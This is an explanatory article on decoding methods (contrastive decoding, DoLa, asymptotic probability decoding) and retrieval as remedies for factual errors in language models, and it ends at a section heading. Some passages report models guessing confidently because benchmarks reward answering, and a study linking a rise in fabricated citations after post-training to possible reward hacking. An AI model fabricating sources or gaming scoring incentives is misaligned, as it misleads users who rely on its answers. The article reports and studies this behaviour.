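# Contrastive decoding and retrieval-augmented generation as ways to reduce factual errors in language model output

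## How a language model picks words, and what counts as a factual error

Contrastive decoding and retrieval-augmented generation are two ways to reduce false statements in the output of large language models, the programs behind chatbots such as ChatGPT. Contrastive decoding changes how a model picks each word. It compares two predictions of the next word, for instance one from a large model and one from a small model, and favours words that are clearly more probable in the better-informed prediction. Retrieval-augmented generation (RAG) fetches documents relevant to a request and adds them to the model's input before it answers. A third method, context-aware decoding, combines the two by comparing one model's predictions with and without the documents. Developers can apply all three methods to an already trained model.

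### From scores to words

A language model reads and writes text in tokens, which may be whole words, parts of words or punctuation marks. *Why Language Models Hallucinate* (Kalai, Nachum and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of "DEEPSEEK", which a model may receive as D/EEP/SEE/K. Splitting the word this way hides its spelling, which probably contributes to the familiar mistake of miscounting letters. In ten trials, the model DeepSeek-V3 counted two or three Ds in the word, which has only one.

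Given the text so far, the model computes a raw score, the logit, for every token in its vocabulary. The softmax function turns these scores into probabilities that add up to 1:

pᵢ = exp(zᵢ / τ) / Σⱼ exp(zⱼ / τ)

Here zᵢ is the logit of token i and τ is the temperature, which the user or developer sets. The result is the next-token distribution. A decoding rule picks one token from it, the program appends that token to the text, and the model computes a new distribution for the next position. Generating a paragraph repeats these steps a hundred or more times.

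Take the prompt "The capital of Australia is" and suppose, with invented numbers, that only four tokens are in play.

| Next token | Logit | τ = 1 | τ = 0.5 | τ = 2 | Nucleus, p = 0.8, τ = 1 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Canberra | 4 | 65.7% | 86.7% | 47.4% | 73.1% |
| Sydney | 3 | 24.2% | 11.7% | 28.7% | 26.9% |
| Melbourne | 2 | 8.9% | 1.6% | 17.4% | 0 |
| Perth | 0 | 1.2% | under 0.1% | 6.4% | 0 |

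Greedy decoding always takes the most probable token, so it answers Canberra. Sampling draws a token at random in proportion to the probabilities, and at temperature 1 it names the wrong city about one time in three. Temperatures below 1 sharpen the distribution, and temperatures above 1 flatten it.

Greedy decoding is often the obvious choice for short factual answers. For longer, open-ended text, Holtzman and colleagues (2019), in *The Curious Case of Neural Text Degeneration*, found that searching for the most probable text produces bland or repetitive output. Sampling from the full distribution has a different problem. The distribution has an unreliable tail of many tokens that are each improbable but together get picked fairly often. Their remedy, nucleus sampling, keeps the smallest set of tokens whose probabilities sum to more than a chosen value p, sets all other probabilities to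 zero and rescales the rest. In the table, p = 0.8 keeps Canberra and Sydney.

Cutting the tail also has a theoretical justification. Finlayson, Koller and colleagues (2023), in *Closing the Curious Case of Neural Text Degeneration*, proved that discarding tokens below a probability threshold can guarantee that every sampled token has a nonzero true probability. "True" here refers to the distribution of language, which includes false statements that people write, such as that Sydney is the capital of Australia. Truncation therefore protects against gibberish much better than against common mistakes. If Sydney had the highest logit, greedy decoding would repeat the error every time.

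### Why a fluent model states falsehoods

Unlucky sampling is therefore only one cause of false output. The other causes are in the distribution itself, and the first to consider is faulty parametric knowledge. Parametric knowledge is what a model learned in training and can recall without a document. A fact may be missing because the training text never contained it, or out of date because the world changed after training ended.

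Strong language models fail to recall facts more often than they lack them. In *Empty Shelves or Lost Keys?*, Calderon, Ben-David and colleagues (2026) tested 13 models on 2,150 facts from Wikipedia. They counted a fact as encoded if a model could usually reproduce it when given the original passage up to the point where the fact appears. They counted it as known only if the model could also answer four differently worded questions about it, two in one direction (where Oasis played its first gig) and two in reverse (which band played its first gig at the Boardwalk club). GPT-5 and Gemini 3, then among the strongest models, encoded 95–98% of the facts but failed to recall 25–33% of them without intermediate reasoning. Reasoning before answering recovered 40–65% of the facts that models had encoded but did not directly know.

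These figures probably overstate the models' coverage, since Wikipedia is commonly used as training data and the selection left out facts that change over time. They still matter for contrastive decoding, because a new rule for picking tokens can help when the right answer is in the distribution but ranks below a wrong one. It can do little about a fact that the model never learned or one that has since changed. Giving the model a document is a more natural remedy in those cases.

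For rare facts, many continuations also have nearly equal probability. Kalai and colleagues asked DeepSeek-V3 for Kalai's birthday three times, telling it to answer only if it knew, and got three different wrong dates. A model can easily learn the form of the answer from other birthdays, but not the particular date, so it spreads the probability over many equally fluent dates.

Kalai and colleagues turn this intuition into a theorem by comparing generation with an easier task: sorting statements into valid ones and errors. Any language model can serve as a sorter. One labels a statement valid if the model gives it a probability above 1/|E|, where |E| is the number of possible erroneous statements. On a test set made half of valid statements and half of random errors, the sorter will misclassify some fraction, and the model's own rate of generating errors then obeys

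error rate ≥ 2 × misclassification rate − |V|/|E| − δ

where |V| is the number of valid statements and δ measures miscalibration: how far the model's total probability for the statements above the cut-off departs from their share in the training distribution. For birthdays |V|/|E| is tiny, because each person has 364 wrong dates. Ordinary pretraining, the first stage, in which a model learns to predict text, pushes δ towards zero. A model that cannot separate right dates from wrong ones must therefore produce wrong ones.

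The theorem implies that if 20% of birthday facts appear exactly once in the training data, a model fresh from pretraining should get at least about 20% of birthdays wrong, even if the data contain no mistakes. In *Calibrated Language Models Must Hallucinate*, Kalai and Vempala (2023) had proved an earlier version that left out prompts and "I don't know" answers. In controlled simulations, Miao and Kearns (2025), in *Hallucination, Monofacts, and Miscalibration*, found that false output rose roughly linearly with the share of facts seen once. In some cases, giving extra weight to about 6% of the training examples halved false output but worsened calibration. A finished product can still avoid such errors, for example by answering only a fixed list of questions and replying "I don't know" to everything else.

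Kalai and colleagues argue that benchmarks are the reason finished chatbots don't decline to answer more often. Most benchmarks give one point for a correct answer and none for a wrong answer or "I don't know", so a guess can never lower the score. Of ten popular benchmarks they examined, nine gave no credit for "I don't know". OpenAI's *Why language models hallucinate* (2025), a plain-language companion to the paper, compares two of the company's models on SimpleQA, a set of hard factual questions. The older o4-mini got 24% right and 75% wrong, and declined on 1%. The newer gpt-5-thinking-mini got 22% right and 26% wrong, and declined on 52%, so a leaderboard that reports only accuracy ranks it below o4-mini.

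Training may also encourage factual errors. According to *On the Fundamental Limits of LLMs at Scale* (2025), human raters often prefer confident, fluent answers to hedged ones, and models trained on those ratings learn to produce such answers. In *Are Fake Citations a Form of Reward Hacking?*, Naboulsi (2026) compared snapshots of open models from successive training stages on 900 questions. The rate of fabricated citations was 4.8% before post-training (the stage that turns a text predictor into an assistant) and 56.7% after. This fits the explanation that training rewards confident answers, but Naboulsi does not regard it as proof. A model that has only learned to follow instructions will also supply more citations when asked for them, and the study did not vary the reward.

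The most direct reply to Kalai and colleagues is Ackermann and Emanuilov's *Incentives or Ontology?* (2025), which argues that the errors come from the transformer, the architecture behind nearly all current language models. They argue that a transformer must always produce some continuation and has no internal way to detect that a continuation lacks support. If so, changing the incentives would alter the style of the output without removing the cause of the errors. Their evidence is a checker from their earlier work that compares each claim with a structured store of facts and blocks any claim that fails. It let no false answers through. This is a good argument for using outside sources of truth, but it doesn't test the effect of a different scoring rule.

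The claim about the inside of the model also looks too strong. *The Commit-Abstain Circuit* (Nguyen, Xu and colleagues, 2026) examined ten models just before they produced the first token of a reply, and subtracted the highest logit among tokens that begin a refusal to answer from the highest logit among all other tokens. This margin separated answerable from unanswerable questions with an average AUROC of 0.81, where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. Yet it still favoured answering on 27% of the unanswerable questions. So these models carry a signal that an answer is unavailable, but it often doesn't lead them to refuse.

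Kalai and colleagues propose that each test state a confidence threshold t in its instructions and deduct t/(1 − t) points for a wrong answer, so that answering raises the expected score only if the probability of being right exceeds t. This remedy is harder to apply than it sounds. Moon (2026), in *Abstention Is Not Threshold Compliance*, tested stated thresholds on twelve snapshots of small open models. At a threshold of 0.75, adding a line that limited the reply to an answer or "I abstain" raised abstention from 20% to 91%. With that line in place, moving the threshold from 0.5 to 0.9 changed abstention by less than one percentage point. The wording therefore affected abstention far more than the number did. These results don't show what would happen if developers had optimised models against such tests for years, which is closer to what Kalai and colleagues propose.

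### Faithful to the document, true to the world

Hallucination usually means output stated as fact that is false, or that is not supported by the source the model was given. Output is factual if it is true and faithful if the source supports it, and these two standards can conflict. Suppose a newspaper reports that a factory fire injured twelve people when the real number was two. A summary of the article that repeats "twelve" is faithful but not factual. Correcting the number to two would make the summary factual but unfaithful.

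A method that makes a model follow its source document more closely directly improves faithfulness, but it improves factuality only to the extent that the document is correct.

Unfaithful output contains two kinds of error. An "intrinsic" error contradicts the source, for example by swapping two names or using the wrong pronoun. An "extrinsic" error adds material that the source neither supports nor refutes, such as blaming a fire on a faulty cable when the article names no cause. The distinction became standard with Maynez and colleagues' *On Faithfulness and Factuality in Abstractive Summarization* (2020). They found at least one of these errors in more than 70% of the one-sentence news summaries that models of the time produced.

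An unsupported addition can still be true. Ji and colleagues (2022), in *Survey of Hallucination in Natural Language Generation*, point out that correct additions might even improve a summary. But over 90% of the additions that Maynez and colleagues examined in the output of early systems were wrong. The training data was partly responsible. *Improved Beam Search for Hallucination Mitigation in Abstractive Summarization* (2022) notes that human-written summaries also contain unsupported additions, and models learn to imitate them.

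### How researchers score the output

For questions with short answers, the strictest measure is exact match, the share of replies identical to a reference answer, ignoring capitals and punctuation. It counts "NYC" as wrong when the reference is "New York City". Token F1 gives partial credit for shared words. It is the harmonic mean of precision (the fraction of the reply's words that appear in the reference) and recall (the fraction of the reference's words that appear in the reply). Its weakness is that plainly false answers can also get partial credit. For example, "14 March 1897" scores 0.67 when the reference is "14 March 1879".

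ROUGE similarly scores a summary by its overlap with a human-written reference summary. ROUGE-1 counts shared single words, ROUGE-2 counts shared pairs of adjacent words, and ROUGE-L uses the longest sequence of words that both texts contain in the same order. If the reference is "The mayor resigned on Monday", the false summary "The mayor resigned on Sunday" scores 80% on ROUGE-1, while the correct paraphrase "On Monday the town leader stepped down" scores 50%. ROUGE also doesn't compare the summary with the article, so a faithful summary loses points for leaving out unsupported details that appear in the reference.

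BERTScore precision is designed to credit paraphrase. A language model converts each token of the output and the reference into a list of numbers that reflects its meaning in context, and the measure averages how closely each output token matches its nearest counterpart in the reference. Synonyms therefore score well, but so can errors such as "Monday" in place of "Sunday", since the two words have similar numbers. Because the score measures only precision, it does not directly penalise omissions. Maynez and colleagues found that ROUGE and BERTScore track faithfulness less well than tests of whether the document implies the summary.

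FactKB and AlignScore compare the output with the document. FactKB is a trained classifier that predicts whether a summary is faithful to its source. *Context-aware Decoding Reduces Hallucination in Query-focused Summarization* (Xu, 2023) reports it alongside ROUGE and BERTScore precision because a decoding method can raise one score and lower another. AlignScore splits the document into passages and the output into sentences, scores how well each passage supports each sentence, and averages the best score for each sentence. It can miss support scattered over several passages, and a high average may obscure one false sentence. Both measures would give a high score to the summary with twelve injured people, and both can do the same for a summary that copies one trivial sentence from the article.

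Researchers increasingly use a model judge, a second language model that grades replies according to written instructions. This works well on short answers. In a sample of 240 replies, Moon found that a model judge agreed with carefully checked labels 97.1% of the time, compared with 83.8% for a program that matched replies to a list of accepted names. But Kalai and colleagues warn that judges sometimes accept a wrong but confident answer. The judge in Naboulsi's study used web searches to check whether cited works existed, and when the searches got worse partway through, it began to classify real works as fabrications. Naboulsi therefore treats the fabrication rates from that period as upper bounds.

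## Contrasting a large model with a small one

Researchers first developed contrastive decoding to reduce two problems in long, open-ended text, and later tried it against false statements. Search tends to produce repetition, and sampling tends to drift off topic. Li, Holtzman and colleagues (2022), in *Contrastive Decoding*, built the method on the observation that small models have both problems more often than large ones. They call the large model the expert and the small one the amateur. If the amateur gives a token a higher probability than the expert does, the token may reflect one of these problems, but if the expert gives it a much higher probability, the token may reflect something that only the expert has learned.

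In the contrastive decoding paper's opening example, the text has already mentioned Honolulu and Hawaii. The large model (the expert) assigns much of its probability to repeating those words, and random sampling could produce "Washington". The expert assigns the correct continuation, "1961", a probability of only 0.1, but contrastive decoding strongly favors it because the small model (the amateur) assigns it a much lower probability.

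### Scoring the next token

The method repeats four steps:

1. Run both models on the text so far to get two next-token distributions.
2. Apply the plausibility constraint, which drops every token whose expert probability is below a fraction β of the expert's top probability. Li and colleagues set this fraction to 0.1 throughout.
3. Score each surviving token by the difference between its two log-probabilities.
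4. Search for the continuation with the highest total score. Li and colleagues used beam search, which keeps the five best partial texts, extends each of them by a token and again keeps the best five.

The score of a token x is therefore

score(x) = log p_expert(x) − log p_amateur(x), if p_expert(x) ≥ β × (highest expert probability)

score(x) = −∞, otherwise

As an invented example, suppose four tokens matter, β = 0.1, and the expert's top probability is 0.50. A token then needs an expert probability of at least 0.05 to remain a candidate.

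| Token | Expert | Amateur | Expert ÷ amateur | Difference in logs | Survives? |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| A | 0.50 | 0.60 | 0.83 | −0.18 | yes |
| B | 0.30 | 0.30 | 1 | 0 | yes |
| C | 0.12 | 0.02 | 6 | 1.79 (ln 6) | yes |
| D | 0.01 | 0.0001 | 100 | 4.61 (ln 100) | no |

Contrastive decoding selects C, although the expert model assigns A about four times the probability. Without the constraint, it would select D, because the expert's tiny probability for D divided by the small model's far smaller one is a large number.

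This happens with real models too. In the Hawaii text, the nonsensical token "NetMessage" has a probability of about 3 × 10⁻⁹ under the expert and 8 × 10⁻¹⁴ under the amateur. The difference in logs is 10.6, well above that of "1961". When Li and colleagues removed the constraint, the output became unreadable. Its MAUVE score, which measures from 0 to 1 how closely generated texts resemble human-written ones, fell from 0.92 to 0.01.

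The constraint also keeps the contrast from overturning easy choices. One of the tokenizers splits "unicorn" into "unic" and "orn". After "unic", both models give "orn" a probability of about 0.99, so its score is only 0.0006, and without the constraint many bad continuations would score higher. With β = 0.1, however, any other token needs an expert probability of at least 0.099 to be considered, and all the other tokens together have only 0.01. "Orn" is therefore the only token left, and it is chosen regardless of its score. The same thing happens whenever the expert's top probability exceeds 1/(1 + β), or about 0.91, so the contrast can change the choice only when the expert is less certain than that.

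### Setting the strength of the contrast

Once a token passes the threshold, the original score ignores how probable the expert thinks it is. A token at 0.06 competes on equal terms with one at 0.50. O'Brien and Lewis (2023), in *Contrastive Decoding Improves Reasoning in Large Language Models*, added an adjustable contrast strength α and worked directly with logits:

z = (1 + α) × z_expert − α × z_amateur

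In terms of probabilities, this multiplies each token's expert probability by (p_expert / p_amateur)^α and then rescales. (Papers disagree about the Greek letters: O'Brien and Lewis write β for the strength and α for the plausibility fraction.)

At α = 0 the result is ordinary decoding. In the example above, α = 0.5 gives A 43%, B 29% and C 28%, so A is still the most likely. At α = 1, A has 29%, B 21% and C 50%. C overtakes A at about α = 0.72. As α grows further, the ranking approaches that of the original score.

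The strength of the contrast, α, can greatly affect accuracy. O'Brien and Lewis tested LLaMA-65B on GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems, and greedy decoding solved 51.0% of them. Contrasting the model with a small amateur raised accuracy to 57.7% at α = 0.25 and 56.8% at α = 0.5, but lowered it to 44.6% at α = 1. They also tested whether the plausibility constraint alone could explain the gains. When they sampled many solutions per problem and took the majority answer, the constraint alone brought no benefit, while the full method with 20 samples raised accuracy from 68.0% to 74.0%. These tests measure reasoning, and O'Brien and Lewis found a slight loss on factual recall.

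Liu, Sap and colleagues (2021) used this arithmetic in *DExperts* to steer models away from toxic language before it was called contrastive decoding. They fine-tuned one GPT-2 model on toxic comments and another on non-toxic ones, then added a multiple of the difference between their logits to the logits of an unmodified GPT-2. The chance of getting at least one toxic continuation in 25 attempts fell from 52.0% to 12.8%. A simpler version without the non-toxic model, which uses exactly the formula above with the toxic model as the amateur, reduced it to 19.1%, with some loss of fluency. DExperts needs examples of the unwanted behaviour to train on. Li and colleagues added the idea that an ordinary small model already shows much of the behaviour one wants to subtract.

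With more recent models, the contrast is usually modest. *Decoupled Contrastive Decoding via Expert-Aligned Drafting* (Liu, Dong and colleagues, 2026), a paper mainly about speed, measures it for pairs such as Llama-3.1-8B with Llama-3.2-1B and Qwen3-8B with Qwen3-1.7B. At 81.1% of positions, the two models' log-probabilities for the winning token differed by less than 1.0, a factor of less than 2.7 in probability. At α = 0.5, a gap of that size changes the token's weight by a factor of at most 1.65. The contrast may still affect the choice at some of those positions, but the expert's own preference probably decides most of them.

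### Choosing the amateur

The amateur should make the same mistakes as the expert, but more often. Li and colleagues used the smallest model in the expert's family as the amateur. They paired GPT-2 XL (1.5 billion parameters) with GPT-2 small (about 100 million), and OPT-13B with OPT-125M. Among the pairs they tried within each family, a wider gap in size generally gave better text. Using the same model in both roles gave highly repetitive text because there was nothing to contrast, and an amateur larger than the expert also made the text worse.

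But an amateur model can be too weak. When the amateur was a trigram model, which predicts each word from the previous two, contrastive decoding got a MAUVE score of only 0.73. A trigram model's mistakes differ too much from a large neural network's for subtracting them to help.

Besides size, Li and colleagues varied the amateur's temperature and how much of the text it received. A high temperature removes the penalty on repetition, and a low one concentrates the penalty on the tokens the amateur rates most likely. Temperatures from 0.5 to 1.5 worked well, and the main experiments used 0.5 for GPT-2 and 1.0 for OPT. They also tried giving the amateur only the last token of the prompt, which favours tokens that depend on the rest of the prompt. Human raters found only a slight benefit. 42.4% rated this version more coherent, while 40.4% preferred the version in which the amateur received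 the full text. Withholding text matters more in context-aware decoding.

The formula compares probabilities token by token, so the two models need the same vocabulary. Models from one family normally share a vocabulary, but models from different families can too. Li and colleagues also paired GPT-J with GPT-2 small, which come from different developers and had different training data but use the same tokenizer, and got a MAUVE score of 0.93.

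An amateur model's limited training can matter as much as its small size. With LLaMA-65B as the expert, O'Brien and Lewis found that a 1.5-billion-parameter amateur improved the GSM8K score. A fully trained 7-billion-parameter amateur lowered the score to 49.9%, just below greedy decoding, but a copy of the same model saved a tenth of the way through training raised it to 57.0%. *Contrastive Decoding for Synthetic Data Generation in Low-Resource Language Modeling* (2025) reports a similar result for models of about 100 million parameters. An early checkpoint was the strongest amateur, and models weakened by randomly switching off units did not consistently match it.

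Tao, Hu and colleagues (2025), in *EpiCoDe*, offer a simple theory of why the match matters. Imagine an ideal model, and let e be the error in the expert's logit for some token and a the error in the amateur's. After contrasting, the error is

(1 + α) × e − α × a

A weak amateur is useful only to the extent that its errors correlate with the expert's. If the amateur makes the same errors k times as strongly, so that a = k × e, the error after contrasting is (1 − α(k − 1)) × e. With α = 0.5 and k = 2, this is half the expert's error. If the two errors are independent, they don't cancel, and the same values give a typical error about 1.8 times the expert's.

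Their experiments show that a mismatch can sharply reduce accuracy. They fine-tuned Qwen2 models on Chinese law, mathematics and logic questions, and used a strengthened version of the 7-billion-parameter model as the expert. An amateur of the same size improved on the ordinary fine-tuned model in all three subjects, by 1.2 to 1.6 percentage points. A 1.5-billion-parameter amateur, fine-tuned on the same data, helped slightly in law and logic but lowered accuracy in mathematics by 7.7 points. In two runs, accuracy fell from around 57% to around 16%. The main experiments averaged ten runs, and if this comparison did too, those two runs account for the whole average loss. That would suggest the smaller amateur is unreliable rather than uniformly harmful, which is still a problem for anyone who wants to deploy it.

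Contrastive decoding can also use several amateur models. In *Multi-Amateur Contrastive Decoding for Text Generation*, Sen and Dasgupta (2025) argue that a single amateur cannot represent repetition, hallucination and drifting style at once. They propose either averaging the penalties from several amateurs or penalising what those amateurs agree on.

### What the 2022 experiments measured

Li and colleagues gave the models the first 32 words of passages from Wikinews, Wikipedia and a collection of stories, and generated 256 more tokens for each. They compared contrastive decoding with nucleus sampling and with typical sampling, which favours tokens whose surprisal (negative log probability) is close to the average under the model's predicted distribution. Sixty people on Amazon Mechanical Turk took a qualifying test, and about 20 passed. Those who passed compared two continuations of a prompt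 at a time, judging which was more fluent (grammatical English) and which was more coherent (on the prompt's topic), or whether the two were similar.

The comparison with nucleus sampling came out as follows. The remaining judgements were "similar".

| Passages | Expert | More coherent: contrastive / nucleus | More fluent: contrastive / nucleus |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| News | GPT-2 XL | 70.8% / 25.0% | 58.3% / 29.7% |
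| News | OPT-13B | 58.5% / 19.5% | 51.8% / 35.9% |
| Wikipedia | GPT-2 XL | 71.4% / 20.2% | 54.8% / 36.9% |
| Wikipedia | OPT-13B | 55.6% / 24.2% | 41.9% / 38.4% |
| Stories | GPT-2 XL | 63.6% / 31.8% | 40.4% / 49.0% |
| Stories | OPT-13B | 61.6% / 28.3% | 44.9% / 25.8% |

On average, raters preferred contrastive decoding 2.6 times as often as nucleus sampling for coherence and 1.4 times as often for fluency. Against typical sampling, the ratios were 6.4 and 3.5.

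The raters did not judge whether the text was true, and coherent text can easily be false. One prompt introduced a 1991 version of the video game *Sonic the Hedgehog*. The nucleus sample turned into an email and then moved on to music charts. The contrastive continuation stayed on the game but wrongly described it as a 1992 expansion pack for *Sonic CD*, which came out in 1993.

The scores suggest the same limit, since a contrastive score can clearly separate repetition from ordinary prose and still barely distinguish a real biography from a made-up one. Li and colleagues compared repetitive text, nucleus samples and the human originals for their Wikipedia prompts. The expert's average log-probability per token was −0.79 for the repetitive text and −3.20 for the human text, so a search for probable text would choose the repetition. The contrastive score reverses this order, with 0.21 for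 the repetitive text and 0.62 for the human text. But the nucleus samples scored 0.59, almost as high as the human text, even though one of them gave an Australian air force officer an invented career in the Yukon.

Li and colleagues also report that the method did not improve summarisation. With a small summarisation model as the amateur, ROUGE scores were lower than with ordinary beam search. They argue that both models' most probable summaries are already good, so subtracting the amateur's log-probabilities removes useful information as well as mistakes.

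Even for open-ended text, contrastive decoding did not outperform every other method. In *An Empirical Study On Contrastive Search And Contrastive Decoding*, Su and Xu (2022) compared it on the same prompts with contrastive search, which, despite its similar name, uses only one model and penalises tokens too similar to those already in the text. Four native speakers judged continuations of 150 prompts, preferring contrastive search in 65.0–68.5% of cases and contrastive decoding in 29.5–33.0%. The margin is large, but an independent replication would be welcome because Su had helped develop contrastive search. Contrastive decoding still had the higher MAUVE scores, which led Su and Xu to conclude that MAUVE doesn't track human preference.

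Newer models changed the comparison again. Shi, Yang and colleagues (2024), in *A Thorough Examination of Decoding Methods in the Era of LLMs*, tested Llama-2-7B on the same three kinds of text. On a MAUVE scale of 0 to 100, contrastive decoding scored 85.2 for news, 85.9 for Wikipedia and 73.3 for books, compared with 95.2, 96.6 and 96.0 for nucleus sampling. The two methods scored much closer together on the chat version, with contrastive decoding ahead on Wikipedia and books. Shi and colleagues found that chat models repeat themselves much less even under greedy decoding, so methods designed to prevent repetition have less to fix. Given Su and Xu's objection to MAUVE, the exact ranking deserves little weight, but the 2022 preferences came from tests on models prone to repetition, a problem that later chat models largely lack.

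### Extrapolating to a larger model

One explanation of contrastive decoding is that it subtracts undesirable tendencies from the large model's output. In *Explaining and Improving Contrastive Decoding*, Chang, Peng and colleagues (2024) give another explanation, that under certain assumptions the contrast predicts the output of a hypothetical, much larger model.

Suppose a token's logit rises from 2 in a small model to 4 in a model 100 times as large. If the trend continues, another hundredfold increase in size will bring it to 6. This is what the contrast computes at α = 1, since 2 × 4 − 2 = 6. In general, if every token's logit follows a straight line when plotted against the logarithm of model size, then

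z_larger = z_expert + α × (z_expert − z_amateur)

which is the same formula as before, and the hypothetical model's size is

s_larger = s_expert × (s_expert / s_amateur)^α

Chang and colleagues state the theorem in terms of the amateur's temperature T, where α = 1/(T − 1) and T > 1. Suppose the expert has 6.9 billion parameters, the amateur has 70 million, and T = 2, which makes α = 1. The expert is about 99 times as large as the amateur, and the hypothetical model is about 99 times as large as the expert, at about 680 billion parameters. At T = 3, which makes α = 0.5, the hypothetical model has only about 69 billion. Their version of the formula subtracts 1/T of the amateur's logit from the expert's, which gives the hypothetical model's distribution at a raised temperature. That temperature is 2 when T = 2.

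The proof does little more than draw the line, so the theorem applies to real models only to the extent that their logits follow one. Still, it helps explain several earlier findings. A smaller amateur gives the extrapolation a longer baseline. Models from one family differ mainly in size, whereas models with different training data also differ in their biases, and the contrast will wrongly amplify that difference. If the amateur's training data mentioned Biden more often, relative to Trump, than the expert's did, the contrast would favour Trump, even in a sentence about who was president in 2022.

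The theorem doesn't cover the original experiments, which used temperatures of 0.5 and 1.0. At T = 1, the formula for the size breaks down and the score gives only the slope of the line. It therefore ranks tokens by how fast their logits grow with model size, regardless of how high those logits already are.

### Obvious blindness and its remedy

Contrastive decoding can pass over an obvious answer that both models already favour, a serious flaw that Chang and colleagues call "obvious blindness". They give the example of a simple question with clues that point to bees. Both models rank "Bees" first, but the large model also gives some probability to "Invertebrates". Because the small model gives this rarer word a very low logit, the contrast lifts it above "Bees", even though it is a less accurate answer, since many invertebrates cannot fly.

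In the earlier worked example, token C likewise beat token A because the amateur gave C so little probability. The arithmetic is the same whether C is "1961" or "Invertebrates", so the two probabilities alone are not enough to distinguish a fact that the small model never learned from an unusual word that it underrates. In the phrase "President of the United States Joe Biden", the contrast at T = 1 pushes the probability of each correct next word close to zero because the amateur also predicts it. A plausibility constraint prevents this when the expert is nearly certain, as with "unicorn". It helps less when several tokens pass it, and a stricter threshold reduces the variety of the output.

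Their remedy, asymptotic probability decoding, replaces the straight line with a curve that levels off. It also works with probabilities, which cannot grow without limit as logits can. For a token whose probability falls as models grow, the curve is

p(s) = p∞ + a × exp(−max(0, b × (s − d)))

where s is the logarithm of model size, a, b and d set the shape of the curve, and p∞ is the probability it approaches for an infinitely large model. For a token whose probability rises, the method fits the same curve to 1 − p. If "Bees" has a high probability at every size, the curve keeps it high.

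Fitting such a curve requires models of intermediate size, and running all of them for every token would be slow. Chang and colleagues therefore run them in advance and record the probabilities that models of several sizes (seven for the Pythia family) give to likely next tokens in a small part of Wikipedia. They then fine-tune the amateur so that contrasting it with the expert yields a value of p∞ consistent with the recorded probabilities. During training, a small auxiliary network predicts the shape of each curve, and a penalty keeps the amateur from changing too much. The new amateur then replaces the old one in the contrastive formula, which adds no computation per token.

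They tested the method on FactualityPrompts, which has 16,000 Wikipedia sentences as prompts, half of them true and half false. For each continuation, the benchmark counts the sentences that the relevant Wikipedia pages support and the named entities that don't appear in those pages. The table gives results for nucleus sampling with p = 0.6, limited to the expert's top 20 tokens.

| Expert and method | Entities not found | Sentences supported | Distinct word pairs | Severe repetition |
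| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Pythia 6.9B, contrastive | 40.9% | 6.0% | 39.6% | 1.5% |
| Pythia 6.9B, asymptotic | 40.0% | 6.6% | 38.8% | 2.7% |
| OPT 6.7B, contrastive | 36.0% | 11.7% | 36.1% | 2.5% |
| OPT 6.7B, asymptotic | 32.3% | 13.4% | 37.0% | 5.2% |

The new method produced fewer unsupported names and more supported sentences with both experts, at similar diversity. The gain was small for Pythia and clearer for OPT. Severe repetition roughly doubled with both, even though the new method derives from one meant to prevent repetition.

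Asymptotic probability decoding also scored higher than contrastive decoding in human ratings, but this adds little certainty. Crowdworkers used search engines to rate the factuality of 150 continuations on a scale from 1 to 5. With the same kind of sampling as in the table, but at p = 0.8, asymptotic probability decoding averaged 2.07 and contrastive decoding 2.00. With a sampling method that adjusts its cut-off at each token, the averages were 2.31 and 2.16. The correlation between two workers rating the same text was only 0.39, and Chang and colleagues warn that the results may not be stable.

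Better evidence for the diagnosis comes from QASC, a set of school science questions tested with and without the relevant facts in the prompt. The measure was perplexity, which is lower when a model gives the correct answer a higher probability. Without the facts, contrastive decoding lowered Pythia's perplexity from 8.13 to 7.74, and the asymptotic method lowered it to 7.77. With the facts, which make the answer much more obvious, contrastive decoding lowered it only from 5.70 to 5.69, while the asymptotic method lowered it to 5.02. This is the pattern expected from obvious blindness, and it suggests that contrasting a large model with a small one helps little when the prompt already contains the answer.

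The asymptotic method did not outperform contrastive decoding with every model family. On CommonsenseQA, a set of everyday reasoning questions, it had lower perplexity than contrastive decoding with Pythia and Qwen1.5 but higher perplexity with OPT. Results on the other question sets were also mixed for OPT and Qwen1.5. The two Qwen1.5 models had 4 billion and 0.5 billion parameters, and Chang and colleagues think this gap is too narrow for either method to work well.

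## Whether contrast makes answers truer when no document is supplied

When no document is supplied, contrastive decoding can help mainly with facts that the model has learned but ranks too low. The best-known attempt to do this, *DoLa* (Chuang, Xie and colleagues, 2023), needs no second model because it takes the amateur's predictions from an earlier layer of the expert itself.

### An earlier layer as the amateur

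A transformer passes text through a stack of layers, of which LLaMA-7B has 32. At each position, every layer adjusts a long list of numbers, and a final component, the vocabulary head, converts the finished list into logits. Because the list changes gradually, applying the head to the list from an earlier layer shows roughly what the model would predict if it stopped there. This technique is called early exit.

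For each new token, DoLa compares the final distribution with the early-exit distributions of several candidate layers. The layer that differs most from the final one becomes the amateur. The measure of difference is the Jensen–Shannon divergence:

JSD(P, Q) = ½ Σ P(x) log(P(x) / R(x)) + ½ Σ Q(x) log(Q(x) / R(x)), where R = (P + Q) / 2

It is zero for identical distributions and ln 2, about 0.69, for distributions with no tokens in common. A large value means that the model changed its prediction a lot after that layer, perhaps because later layers added factual knowledge. DoLa then scores each token by

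score(x) = log p_final(x) − log p_early(x)

and applies the usual plausibility constraint with β = 0.1.

Chuang and colleagues illustrate the idea with the capital of Washington State. Seattle has a high probability in every layer, presumably because it fits the sentence grammatically. The probability of Olympia, the right answer, rises only in the later layers. Suppose, with invented numbers, that Seattle's probability rises from 0.40 in the early layer to 0.45 in the final one, and Olympia's from 0.05 to 0.30. Greedy decoding picks Seattle, which has the higher final probability. DoLa picks Olympia, because dividing the final probability by the early one gives about 1.1 for Seattle and 6 for Olympia.

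Some evidence supports the premise that language models settle on factual words in their later layers. When LLaMA-7B wrote that Wole Soyinka was the first Nigerian to win the Nobel Prize, in 1986, its predictions for the name and the year kept changing in the last few layers, while its predictions for words such as "was" and "the" had settled by the middle layers. In a larger check on news text, the layer that differed most from the final one was among layers 20 to 30 for 59% of tokens in names, compared with 22% of other tokens. This evidence does not show whether the model settles on the correct names.

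DoLa also needs some tuning. Chuang and colleagues divided each model's layers into two to four ranges and used labelled examples to choose the range from which it picks its amateur layer. The highest range worked best on one of their two main benchmarks and the lowest on the other. They suggest that contrasting with high layers suits short answers made up mostly of key facts, while contrasting with low layers suits whole sentences with many ordinary words.

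### Results on TruthfulQA and FACTOR

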